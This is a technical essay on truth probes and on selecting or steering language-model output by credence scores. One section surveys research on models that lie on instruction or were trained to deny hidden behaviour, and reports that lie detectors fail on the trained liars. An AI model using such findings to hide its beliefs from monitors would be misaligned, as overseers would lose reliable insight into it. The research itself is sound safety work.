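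A model has no basis for judging some statements true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* studies this with sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", alongside true and false sentences about cities, medicines and word meanings. All three subjects include negated sentences. Two-class probes confidently labeled many of the sentences about invented things true or false, even with an added rule that allowed them to abstain.

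The paper's own probe learns separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither" and converts the three scores into probabilities. It uses every token in the sentence instead of only the last one. In these tests, it classified sentences better than the two-class probes and transferred better to new subjects. Part of the advantage arises because only the three-class probes were trained on examples of invented names.

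The directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites. Their *effective rank*, which is 1 when both lie on a single line and 2 when they are perpendicular and equally long, was 1.93 for the new probe and 1.73 for a simpler three-class probe. A low score for "true" therefore doesn't imply a high score for "false". For example, a sentence could get 0.10 for "true", 0.15 for "false" and 0.75 for "neither". Ignoring "neither" would give a credence of 0.40, which looks like mild doubt and hides the fact that the model probably has no relevant information.

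The third direction is harder to interpret. Many people would call the sentence false if Staakess and Marbate don't exist. The "neither" score may also just detect names the model has never encountered, so real but obscure towns would be a better test of missing knowledge. The paper says its invented statements are a stand-in and more natural examples are needed.

### Insincere and misleading text

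Insincere text can differ from what a model may believe. Long and colleagues told models that they were dishonest assistants and should assess statements incorrectly. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on simple statements fell from 97% to 10%, while Mistral 7B largely failed to follow the instruction and stayed at 92%. Linear probes on the activation just before the answer could predict the instructed answer, "True" or "False", under both honest and dishonest prompts.

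Those probes may track the model's upcoming answer rather than the statement's truth. Long and colleagues think that the truth signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt. When a model reliably gives the opposite of the truth, a probe can predict its answer either by detecting the answer or by detecting the truth and reversing it. Applying one probe to both prompts would help distinguish these possibilities, because a probe that detects truth should give the same output when the instruction changes.

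*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares ways to detect lies, which it defines as statements the model believes to be false. It uses five situations in which versions of Claude lied, for example because the user seemed to want the answer for a harmful purpose. The detection methods could use labeled text on unrelated subjects but no labeled examples from these situations.

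Asking the same model, in a separate prompt, whether the text contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method first trained the model further on examples of honesty, which raised this to 0.88. Linear truth probes did poorly in initial tests on two of the five situations, and the team stopped working on them, so the comparison is incomplete. The activations did contain useful information in at least one case, where a single feature for "correct multiple-choice answer" in Claude Haiku 3.5 perfectly detected the lies told under suspicion of harm.

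Lies that a model has learned in training can be harder for probes to detect than lies it tells on request. In 2026, researchers trained 13 models to deny hidden behavior that the models described in their chains of reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on request, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. A classifier that read the chains of reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used those chains to confirm what the models believed.

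A text can also mislead without containing anything false. Suppose someone asks whether a used car is safe, and a model answers that the car passed its last inspection but omits that the inspection was nine years ago. A perfect truth probe would give this answer a credence of nearly 1. One would have to write out the reader's likely conclusion, "The car is safe to drive", and score it separately to detect the problem.

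## Why a score for finished text calls for search

A program with a reliable probe could flag doubtful answers, or write several answers and return the one most likely to be true. But a probe can only assign a credence to a finished text, so the program first has to find good texts to score. Generating probable text requires no such search, because the model computes the text's probability token by token as it writes.

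### One number has factors and the other doesn't

Each factor of the sequence probability depends only on the text so far, so a program can sample a text with one forward pass per token, without considering any other text. If the text already exists, a single pass yields all the factors. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) use such a pass in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* to calculate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage from its training data.

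A credence has no such factors. "Charles Darwin" may have a credence of 0.96 as an answer, but "Charles" alone is neither true nor false, so there is no credence for it to contribute. Finding the text $y$ with the highest credence $c(y)$ means solving

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \; c(y)$$

over all possible texts. Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, describe summarization in the same way, as a search for the highest-scoring of all possible summaries. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $T$ positions, there are up to $V^T$ candidates. For 32,000 tokens and 20 positions, that is about $10^{90}$.

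Finding the most *probable* text also requires a search. Suppose a model starts an answer with "The" with probability 0.6 and with "Charles" with probability 0.4. The most probable ending after "The" has probability 0.5, so the whole answer has probability 0.30. The most probable ending after "Charles" has probability 0.98, so that answer has probability 0.39. Greedy decoding picks "The" and misses the more probable answer. *Beam search* makes this mistake less often because it keeps several beginnings at every step instead of one, but *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee the most probable text. Sampling takes less compute because it doesn't look for a maximum.

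The factors make the search for probable text easier because none of them exceeds 1, so a text can't be more probable than any of its beginnings. Once a program has found an answer with a probability of 0.39, it can drop every beginning whose probability is lower, which leaves at most two beginnings of any given length. This rule is little use for long texts, where even the best probability may be $10^{-20}$. Credence doesn't allow this shortcut, because added words can turn a false statement into a true one. For example, "The Sun goes around the Earth" is false, but "The Sun goes around the Earth, according to Ptolemy" is true.

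### Prefix values

There is an exact way to build credence into the choice of each token, if the goal is to sample good texts rather than to find the single best one. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, start from a target that multiplies each text's probability by a score for the finished text. With credence as the score, the target is

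$$P^*(y) = \frac{P(y)\, c(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y P(y)\, c(y)$$

where $Z$ is the average credence of the texts that the model writes. If every true text had a credence of 1 and every false one 0, this target would contain only true texts, in the same proportions in which the model already writes them.

To sample from the target one token at a time, a program needs the *prefix value*. This is the average credence of the finished texts that the model would produce from an unfinished one:

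$$\bar{c}(y_1, \dots, y_t) = \sum_{\text{endings}} P(\text{ending} \mid y_1, \dots, y_t)\; c(\text{whole text})$$

Before the first token, the prefix value is $Z$. Once the text is finished, it is simply the credence. The new probability of each token is the old one times the ratio of the prefix values after and before it:

$$P^*(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \; \frac{\bar{c}(y_1, \dots, y_t)}{\bar{c}(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

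These probabilities sum to 1 because the value of a prefix is the average of the values of its one-token extensions. Multiplying the probabilities over a whole text cancels every prefix value except the last, $c(y)$, and the first, $Z$, which leaves $P(y)\,c(y)/Z$, as required.

Suppose a model can open an answer in two ways:

| Opening | Probability | Prefix value | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
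| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| **Overall** | 1 | | 0.26 | 1 |

Dividing each product by the overall value, 0.26, gives the new probabilities. Opening B becomes three times as likely as before, though A is still more likely.

*Rejection sampling* reaches the same target without prefix values. The program writes a complete draft, accepts it with probability equal to the draft's credence, and otherwise starts again. On average it accepts 26% of drafts, so it needs about 3.8 drafts (1/0.26) per accepted text.

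The improvement may be modest. If every text that starts with A has a credence of 0.2 and every text that starts with B has 0.8, the average credence is 0.38 for accepted texts, up from 0.26 for all drafts. A program can favor texts with high credence more strongly by accepting each draft with a probability equal to a power of its credence. With the fourth power, 97% of accepted texts would start with B, but rejection sampling would need an average of about 24 drafts for each accepted text.

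*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves a one-to-one correspondence between models that score whole texts and models that predict the next token. So some next-token model has exactly the reweighted probabilities, but they are hard to compute because a prefix value is a sum over every possible ending. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes the same difficulty in computing $Z$ for models that score whole texts.

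For some scores, there may be no efficient next-token model. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) points out that a standard language model's computation per token grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length, so it can't represent a distribution whose next-token probabilities take more computation than that. In factoring, for example, checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, but knowing which first digit can lead to a correct answer amounts to already knowing a factor. Nobody has published a fast method for factoring numbers with hundreds of digits on ordinary computers.

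One can estimate a prefix's value by sampling endings, but doing this at every token takes a lot of compute. A 100-token answer with 10 candidate tokens at each position, 20 sampled endings per candidate, and an average of 50 tokens per ending requires a million forward passes. Rejection sampling in the example needs about 385 forward passes.

### Why a truth probe doesn't supply prefix values

The probe's output on unfinished text is not a substitute for the prefix value, which depends on how the model is likely to finish the text. Suppose a model has written "*The Origin of Species* appeared in" and would now give a wrong year 70% of the time. If the credences of the finished sentences are accurate, the prefix value is 0.3. Yet the text so far contains no false claim for the probe to detect.

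Training the probe only on finished texts also doesn't ensure that it scores unfinished ones correctly. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for *reward models*, networks trained to score responses by how much people would like them. A reward model trained only on complete responses can give any scores to unfinished ones (prefixes). For example, it could give 0 to every prefix and the right score to every complete response. A program that used these scores to adjust each token's probability would change nothing until the last token. A linear probe can't give arbitrary scores, because it applies the same weights to every activation, but nothing in its training makes its scores for prefixes correct.

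A probe can learn prefix values if its training data contain prefixes. To make such data, researchers have the model write many texts, label each text true or false, and give every prefix the label of the text it came from. Each label reflects only one of many possible endings, but minimizing cross-entropy moves the probe's output toward the average label, which is the share of endings that result in a true text. The probes that Orgad and colleagues trained at the end of the question already estimate the prefix value of an answer that hasn't begun.

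Rashid and colleagues train reward models on prefixes in much the same way, with each prefix inheriting the preference between the two complete responses. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) adds a filter that drops a pair of prefixes if a reward model for complete responses ranks them in the opposite order to the finished texts. This makes the labels more consistent but can distort the values. If one prefix leads to the better text 60% of the time and the filter drops the other 40% of cases, the trained model will rate that prefix as if it always won. The filter also uses a model trained on complete responses to score prefixes, which Rashid and colleagues warn against.

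The value of a prefix also depends on which model finishes the text. A better model might turn the same opening into a true answer more often, and even changing the sampling temperature alters the average over completions. A credence for a finished text doesn't depend on either.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a prefix by its best possible ending instead of its average one. If 1% of a prefix's endings have a credence of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, the average is 0.108 and the best is 0.9. With exact values for the best ending, a program could find the highest-scoring text by choosing the highest-valued token at each step. But the best ending might be one the model would almost never write, and it might score well only because of an error in the probe.

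### What each search costs

The table compares four methods for a text of $T$ tokens. The example column assumes 100 tokens, an average credence of 0.26, and the settings in the first column.

| Method | Forward passes | Example | Unfinished texts in memory | What it has to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N ($N = 10$) | $N T$ | 1,000 | 1, or $N$ if run in parallel | $N$ finished texts |
| Rejection sampling | $T / Z$ on average | 385 | 1 | Every finished draft |
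| Beam search ($B = 10$ prefixes, $k = 10$ next tokens for each) | $B T$ to $B k T$ | 1,000 to 10,000 | $B$ | $B k$ prefixes per position |
| Tree search ($S = 200$ rounds) | Up to $S T$ | Up to 20,000 | A tree of prefixes | Prefixes, or finished texts written from them |

In best-of-N, the program writes $N$ complete texts and returns the one with the highest score. Tree search can go back to an earlier branch. In a common version, the program repeatedly picks a promising prefix, writes an ending, scores the finished text, and uses the score to update the estimated value of each prefix on that branch. This version can therefore use a probe for finished text, but it needs many endings before the estimates are reliable.

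How much computation beam search takes depends on how the program scores prefixes. If the score is sequence probability, one pass over a prefix gives the probabilities of every one-token extension. A probe needs the activation of each extension, which takes a separate pass for every candidate token. Zhao and colleagues avoid the separate passes by training a function that gives values for all possible next tokens at once.

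Zhao and colleagues use their values in *sequential Monte Carlo*, a method related to beam search that samples prefixes instead of always keeping those with the highest scores. It extends each prefix in a set by one token, then randomly copies some and drops others, with each prefix's expected number of copies proportional to how much its value rose. In the example with two openings, about nine of ten prefixes would start with A and one with B. After the copying step, about seven would start with A and three with B. At the end, the program uses the real score of each finished text to correct for errors in the estimated values, though it needs many more prefixes when the estimates are poor.

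A program can also search over units larger than a token, such as reasoning steps. In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) had a model write $P$ candidate steps for each of $B$ partial arguments, and a second model chose which $B$ of the resulting arguments to keep. With 20 tokens per step, this takes one-twentieth as many scores as choosing among the same number of candidates after every token. A step also ends in a complete statement, which suits a truth probe better than half a sentence does. A true step may still not help reach the answer, so Creswell and Shanahan trained the second model to classify a step as correct only if it was both valid and on the shortest path to the answer.

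Scoring finished texts with a linear probe adds almost no computation to generating them, and larger probes also add little. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear score that draws on every layer and every token. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the score has about 180,000 weights, while most of the reward models it is compared with have around 7 billion. Replacing such a reward model with a probe removes most of the computation needed for scoring, but the program still has to generate all the candidates.

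Rashid and colleagues estimated the extra computation for best-of-10 and for a search that scores ten candidate tokens at each position. Best-of-10 adds nine times the cost of writing one response. The search added 4.3 times for GPT2-large, but only 0.47 times for Llama-2-7B, because the reward model was about 20 times smaller than the language model. They also compared the results by average reward on 100 prompts, which can be compared only within a row:

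| Task | Search with scores trained on full texts | Search with scores trained on prefixes | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| Dialogue | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
| General instructions (UltraFeedback) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

Training on prefixes clearly helped with the summaries, but best-of-10 did much better on the other two tasks. When GPT-4 compared pairs of responses, it also chose best-of-10 more often on those two tasks. These rewards measure what people like, so the results may not carry over to truth, but they suggest that errors in prefix values can outweigh the benefit of using less compute for search.

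### The limit on sampling

Best-of-N can only return a text that the model has written. If each sample has a probability $p$ of being correct, the chance that $N$ samples include a correct one is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.001$, a thousand samples have a 63% chance of containing a correct answer. With $p = 0.0001$, the chance is only 10%. Even a perfect probe cannot raise these figures. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the probe would have ranked some correct answers first but could not select them, because they never appeared in the 1,000 samples.

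The number of samples needed grows in proportion to $1/p$. To be 95% sure of at least one correct answer, a program needs about 300 samples for $p = 0.01$, 3,000 for $p = 0.001$ and 30,000 for $p = 0.0001$. Rejection sampling has the same limit, since its drafts come from the same distribution.

Searching over prefixes can do better because it changes what the model writes. Suppose the opening of a correct answer has a probability of 0.01, and the rest has a probability of 0.01 given that opening, so the full answer has a probability of 0.0001. If good prefix values led the program to try this opening every time, 100 samples would contain the correct answer 63% of the time. This advantage depends entirely on recognizing that the opening is promising before the rest of the answer is written.

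Beam search by probability partly solves this problem, because it can find texts that are likely at every step. Cooper and colleagues looked for close matches to a passage from *The Great Gatsby* in the output of Llama 2 7B. The matches had a total probability of roughly 0.01. Beam search found most of them with about as much computation as 20 ordinary samples, which found none. But beam search drops any text that doesn't stay among the most probable at every position. It usually drops a true answer early if the model gives that answer a low probability, so keeping probable prefixes doesn't replace knowing their values.

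### Why the highest score overstates the truth

More candidates also give the probe more chances to be wrong. Suppose the real chances that a model's answers are true vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the probe's errors have the same standard deviation. If both are roughly normal and independent, choosing the highest-scoring answer has these results on average:

| Candidates | Score of the chosen answer | Its real chance of being true | Overstatement |
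|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.23 |

Choosing by score helps, but the score rises twice as fast as the chance of truth, because here a high score comes half from a good answer and half from a scoring error in its favor. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

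Better calibration can remove the overstatement. In this example, halving each score's distance from 0.5 makes every score equal the average real chance that the answers with that score are true, and choosing the highest score no longer biases it. A probe trained with cross-entropy would learn this correction if its training texts resembled the candidates. The overstatement comes from errors that calibration on ordinary answers hasn't corrected, such as those on unfamiliar questions or among the very highest scores, where there are few labeled texts. A direct remedy is to run the whole selection on questions with known answers and calibrate the scores of only the chosen texts.

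In this example, more candidates never make the chosen answer worse, but they can when errors in the score are rare but large. Suppose that 2% of a model's answers are false but score higher than any true answer. Four samples contain at least one of these 8% of the time, while 64 samples do so 73% of the time.

Guo and colleagues found declines of this kind. They had Llama-3.2-3B write up to 64 solutions to each of 500 grade-school math problems, and chose among them with Math-Shepherd-7B, a reward model that scores solutions from their text. A single sample was right 53.0% of the time, and the chosen solution was right 54.8% with 4 candidates, 49.8% with 16 and 43.4% with 64. When a different model wrote the solutions, choosing among 64 candidates with the same reward model raised accuracy from 79.6% to 86.8%. The decline therefore seems to depend on which errors the writing model makes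 and whether the reward model can detect them. A probe trained on one model's answers could have the same weakness on new kinds of questions.

Searching for the most probable text can also make the output worse. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) describes the beam search curse, in which widening the beam raises the probability of the text found but often lowers its quality. In the paper's tests on CNN and Daily Mail news articles, summaries from one version of beam search scored 28.0 for overlap with human-written summaries, while those from greedy decoding scored 30.7.

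### True answers that say nothing

Even a perfect truth probe would be a poor guide by itself, because the claims most certain to be true are often uninformative. In reply to "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", the answer "the author of *The Origin of Species*" can't be false. Longer answers are also at a disadvantage because each added claim could be wrong, so a single sentence from a biography would usually score higher than the whole biography.

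The problem grows with the number of candidates. If a model gives an evasive answer 1% of the time, and evasive answers get the highest credence, best-of-10 returns one about 10% of the time and best-of-100 about 63% of the time. Sampling in proportion to probability times credence is much safer. Credence can't exceed 1, so if the average credence is 0.26, evasive answers can make up at most 1% divided by 0.26, or about 3.8%, of the samples. The model's own probabilities keep most answers relevant.

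A program that picks the highest score needs a separate term for relevance. One option is to multiply the credence by the chance that the text answers the question, which another classifier could estimate. The numbers here are invented:

| Answer | Credence | Chance that it answers the question | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Darwin | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Someone with an interest in nature | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
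| Alfred Wallace | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| The author of *The Origin of Species* | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training labels can help a probe penalize evasive replies. A probe trained to predict whether a reply matches the known answer, like that of Orgad and colleagues, should give evasive replies a low score, as long as its training data included some marked as wrong. A probe trained on true and false statements isn't trained to do this.

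Declining to answer is sometimes the best choice, and a relevance term shouldn't rule it out. Creswell and Shanahan's system returned "Unknown" when its reasoning hadn't reached an answer within a set number of steps. It answered 88.1% of one set of logic problems correctly, and was almost always right on the problems it didn't mark "Unknown". Deciding when to decline requires choosing a penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining earns 0, an answer with credence $c$ has an expected score of $c - 3(1-c) = 4c - 3$. The program should then answer only if $c$ is above 0.75, so it needs a calibrated credence for the chosen text.

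## Experiments that select or steer text with activation scores

Best-of-N is the easiest of these searches to build because it only requires scoring finished texts. It helps most when a model gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others, as often happens in mathematics. It helped less with obscure facts in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, where using a probe to choose among 1,000 answers gained only 2.5 percentage points over greedy decoding.

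### A weighted average over tokens

SWIFT, the linear score that Guo and colleagues developed for best-of-N, uses the activations from every layer at every token of a solution. At each token $t$ it joins these activations into one long vector and computes two weighted sums of it. The first is a reward $r_t$, which can be any number. A sigmoid turns the second into a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score of the whole solution is

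$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

A plain average can hide one bad token in a long solution, and the gates prevent this. Suppose 99 tokens have a reward of 1 and the last one, a wrong final number, has a reward of −3. The plain average is 0.96, and its sigmoid is 0.72. If the gates are 0.01 for the ordinary tokens and 0.9 for the final number, $R$ is −0.90, and its sigmoid is 0.29.

For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 weights, two for each of the 4,096 numbers per token in the embedding and in each of the 32 layers. Guo and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy on 6,000 questions per dataset, with eight solutions to each. They compared it with much larger reward models that take the text of a solution as input and were trained on 80,000 to 750,000 questions.

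On 500 competition problems from MATH, a single solution from Llama-3.2-3B was right 39.0% of the time. Using SWIFT to choose among candidate solutions raised accuracy to 49.8% with 4 candidates, 54.6% with 16 and 53.6% with 64. The drop from 16 to 64 candidates amounts to five problems and may be chance.

SWIFT had an advantage over most of its rivals because it was trained on solutions that the same model had written to the same kind of problem. Guo and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned one rival, Eurus-7B, on such solutions. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, averaged over three models and over 4, 16 and 64 candidates. Skywork is an 8-billion-parameter reward model that did not get this extra training.

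| Questions | Skywork | Eurus, fine-tuned | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.2 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

After fine-tuning, Eurus nearly matched SWIFT on GSM8K but remained 3 to 8 points behind on the other benchmarks. Training on data similar to the test questions therefore explains some of SWIFT's lead over the other methods, but probably not all of it.

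Guo and colleagues also trained the same gated average on the models' logits, which some companies share with customers. This test separates the benefit of using activations from the benefit of training on labels. The logit version averaged 52.8% on MATH, compared with 57.5% for activations and 45.7% for a single sample. Training on labelled logits therefore achieved about 60% of SWIFT's gain over a single sample.

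The tokens that contribute most to the score are numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer" and "boxed", and the marker that ends the response. Some of the gain may therefore come from rejecting solutions that never reach a properly formatted answer, and a classifier that uses only visible features of the text could reject those too.

When a score is a weak guide to correctness, choosing from more candidates can lower accuracy. This happened on GSM8K with Math-Shepherd, the rival reward model, and the drop was larger on CoinFlip, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips. With solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, CoinFlip accuracy fell from 62.4% with 4 candidates to 40.4% with 16 and 15.2% with 64. The highest-scoring of 64 solutions was therefore usually wrong, whereas guessing would be right about half the time.

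### Scoring the ends of reasoning steps

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, August 2026) uses far fewer activations. It splits each solution into steps at blank lines and similar breaks, and keeps only the final-layer activation at the end of each step. A small network with about 2 million parameters combines these activations into one score. The network has its own attention layers, so the score can depend on how the steps relate to one another.

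They train the network to rank solutions to the same problem. For a correct solution with score $s_i$ and an incorrect one with score $s_j$, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

averaged over all such pairs. Scores of 2 and 1 in the right order cost 0.31, and the same scores in the wrong order cost 1.31. This is a smooth version of counting the pairs in the wrong order, so it directly improves $K$, the share of pairs that a score ranks correctly. With solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-8 accuracy on GSM8K was 85.9% with this loss and 83.9% with cross-entropy.

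But the scores are no longer credences. Adding 5 to every score for one problem leaves the loss unchanged, so a probable answer to one problem and an improbable answer to another may both score 3. A program that must also decide when to decline to answer would need another step to convert the scores into probabilities.

Li and Zhu tested the method on four sizes of Qwen3 and four sets of math problems. It matched or beat a text-reading network with 55 million parameters in 15 of the 16 combinations. They also compared it with simple scores that need no training, such as sequence probability, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, and length, and reported the best of these for each combination. The table gives best-of-8 accuracy for two of the models.

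| Problems | Qwen3-1.7B, best simple score | Qwen3-1.7B, HSRM | Qwen3-8B, best simple score | Qwen3-8B, HSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.2 | 85.6 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| MATH-500 | 76.4 | 77.3 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| AIME | 7.4 | 9.1 | 19.3 | 17.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.0 | 41.6 | 51.4 | 53.0 |

HSRM's lead averages only 0.6 percentage points over all 16 combinations. The comparison favors the simple scores, since nobody knows in advance which of them will do best. Still, plain sequence probability, which takes no extra computation, won in seven of the 16 cases. The AIME test had 70 problems, so a difference of 1.6 points there is about one problem.

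A text-only version of HSRM's network reached an AUROC of just 0.519 within problems, compared with 0.714 for activations at the ends of steps. But the text-only version had to be trained to process language from the solutions to 500 problems, while the activations come from an already trained language model. A Qwen reward model with 7 billion parameters, which also starts from a trained language model, about matched HSRM on GSM8K and beat it on harder problems, especially AIME. The main benefit of activations here may be that they allow good scoring with little added computation. Li and Zhu estimate that scoring a candidate with HSRM takes about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that the 7-billion-parameter model needs.

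Raising the number of candidates from 8 to 64 improved accuracy by at most 1.2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500. Li and Zhu suggest that in many cases there was little left to gain, but Llama-3.1-8B still had much to gain on MATH-500. When it wrote eight solutions to each problem, at least one was correct for 87.1% of the problems, but HSRM selected a correct one for only 56.8%.

When a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer, activation scores can work better if they use only the text after the chain. With Qwen3-4B, HSRM's AUROC within MATH-500 problems was 0.672 when it used the whole chain and 0.884 when it used only the text after it. Best-of-8 accuracy rose much less, from 86.3% to 87.0%. A model may try a wrong approach and abandon it, so an activation in the middle of the chain can reflect an error that the final answer doesn't contain.

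### Judges that read the text

A large language model can also judge candidates from their text alone, with no access to the activations of the model that wrote them. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, ask a judge to rate a solution on a 20-point scale. Most such systems take the single rating that the judge writes, which often leaves two solutions tied. They instead average over the probabilities of all 20 ratings:

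$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{20} p(v_g)\, \phi(v_g)$$

Here $v_g$ is the token for rating $g$, and $\phi(v_g)$ is its value. If a judge gives one solution a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 16, and gives another a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 10, the usual method scores both as 15, but their averages are 15.4 and 13. The formula extends P(True) from two possible replies to twenty.

On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, ordinary ratings left 27% of comparisons tied. Using the probabilities of 20 ratings instead of one rating raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 repeated judgments raised it less, from 74.7% to 77.4%.

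The judge sees two solutions at a time, so comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 judgments. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number by first comparing each candidate with two others, then comparing all of them with a few leaders. With three leaders this takes at most 74 judgments, each requiring a large model to read two long solutions. SWIFT would need 20 weighted averages of activations that the program already has.

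Judges can also score partial answers, so they can guide a search over prefixes. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tests this on open-ended questions about medicine and science. Each question comes with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. At every step, the writing model produces several continuations, and the judge rates how likely each is to become a good complete answer. The program keeps and extends the highest-rated ones. The table gives the average rubric score, as a percentage, with Qwen3-30B as the judge.

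| Writing model and subject | No search | 4 continuations, keep 1 | 8, keep 2 | 20, keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

The judge's rating explicitly estimates the value of a prefix, and it helped the weaker generating model a lot. But for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, even the largest search did no better than generating a single answer. Choosing among finished answers was more reliable, beating a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40.

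These gains would be smaller in ordinary use. The judge and the separate model that graded the results both had the rubric, so the search favored answers that cover a known list of points. An answer can cover every point and still add a false claim that the list doesn't mention.

Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty because each problem has a known answer. Li and Zhu labeled about 255,000 solutions by using a program to check their final answers, then had a language model recheck the doubtful ones against the known answer. This changed only 3.1% of the labels, almost always because the program had missed a correct answer in an unusual format. Biographies and legal memos have no answer key, so success at selecting math solutions is limited evidence about selecting true prose.

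### Predictions from the first token

A system that scores an answer early could stop generating a bad one before finishing it. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used the activations at an answer's first token to predict whether the answer would be correct. They used a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, and tested six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on trivia questions and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

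The classifier's headline accuracy is about 75%, but always guessing the more common outcome is also fairly accurate. On trivia, the classifier averaged 74% over the six models, compared with 63% for the constant guess. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 78.5% and 73.5%. The average AUROC was about 0.68, below the 0.72 to 0.77 that Orgad and colleagues' linear probes reached at the end of a question. The choice of classifier may be partly responsible, since a decision tree tests one number at a time and a truth signal can be spread thinly over thousands of them.

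The team ranked answers better with another set of inputs, reaching an average AUROC of 0.81 on trivia. They converted every layer's activations into next-token probabilities and measured properties such as how spread out those probabilities were. The most informative measures came from the final layer, where the probabilities are the model's actual output. These inputs also covered more of the text than the first token, so this isn't a clean comparison between activations and outputs.

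The first-token score has the form of a prefix value, because its labels record whether the finished answer was right. Search requires comparing different beginnings of an answer to the *same* question, but the training data paired each question with only one answer, and a classifier can do well on it just by recognizing hard questions. Its score could help a system decide when to look something up or decline to answer, but it may be useless for choosing between two openings.

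### Invented names in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, score an answer while the model is writing it. They train a probe to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. The probe scores each token between 0 and 1, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Taking the maximum is useful because the error may be in a single token, such as the last digits of the year in "born in 2002".

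They compared a linear probe with a probe trained jointly with *LoRA adapters*, small sets of added weights that modify the model's layers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

| Text | Next-token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
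| Long medical answers | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Math solutions | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

Probes lead output scores by the most on long answers. Many different words could plausibly come next in an essay, so high entropy often reflects a choice of wording rather than doubt about a fact. Entropy can do very well on trivia, where it reached 0.938 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, above the linear probe's 0.918.

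Probes trained on short answers didn't transfer well to long text, where their AUROC was about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long text. On short answers, the probes trained on long text trailed by less than 0.05. Probes did transfer between models. When one model read another's text, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on its own text. Someone could therefore check a closed model's output by running it through an open model, though this requires an additional pass. The transfer between models also suggests that these probes mostly detect what a reader can tell about the text and depend little on the state of the model that wrote it.

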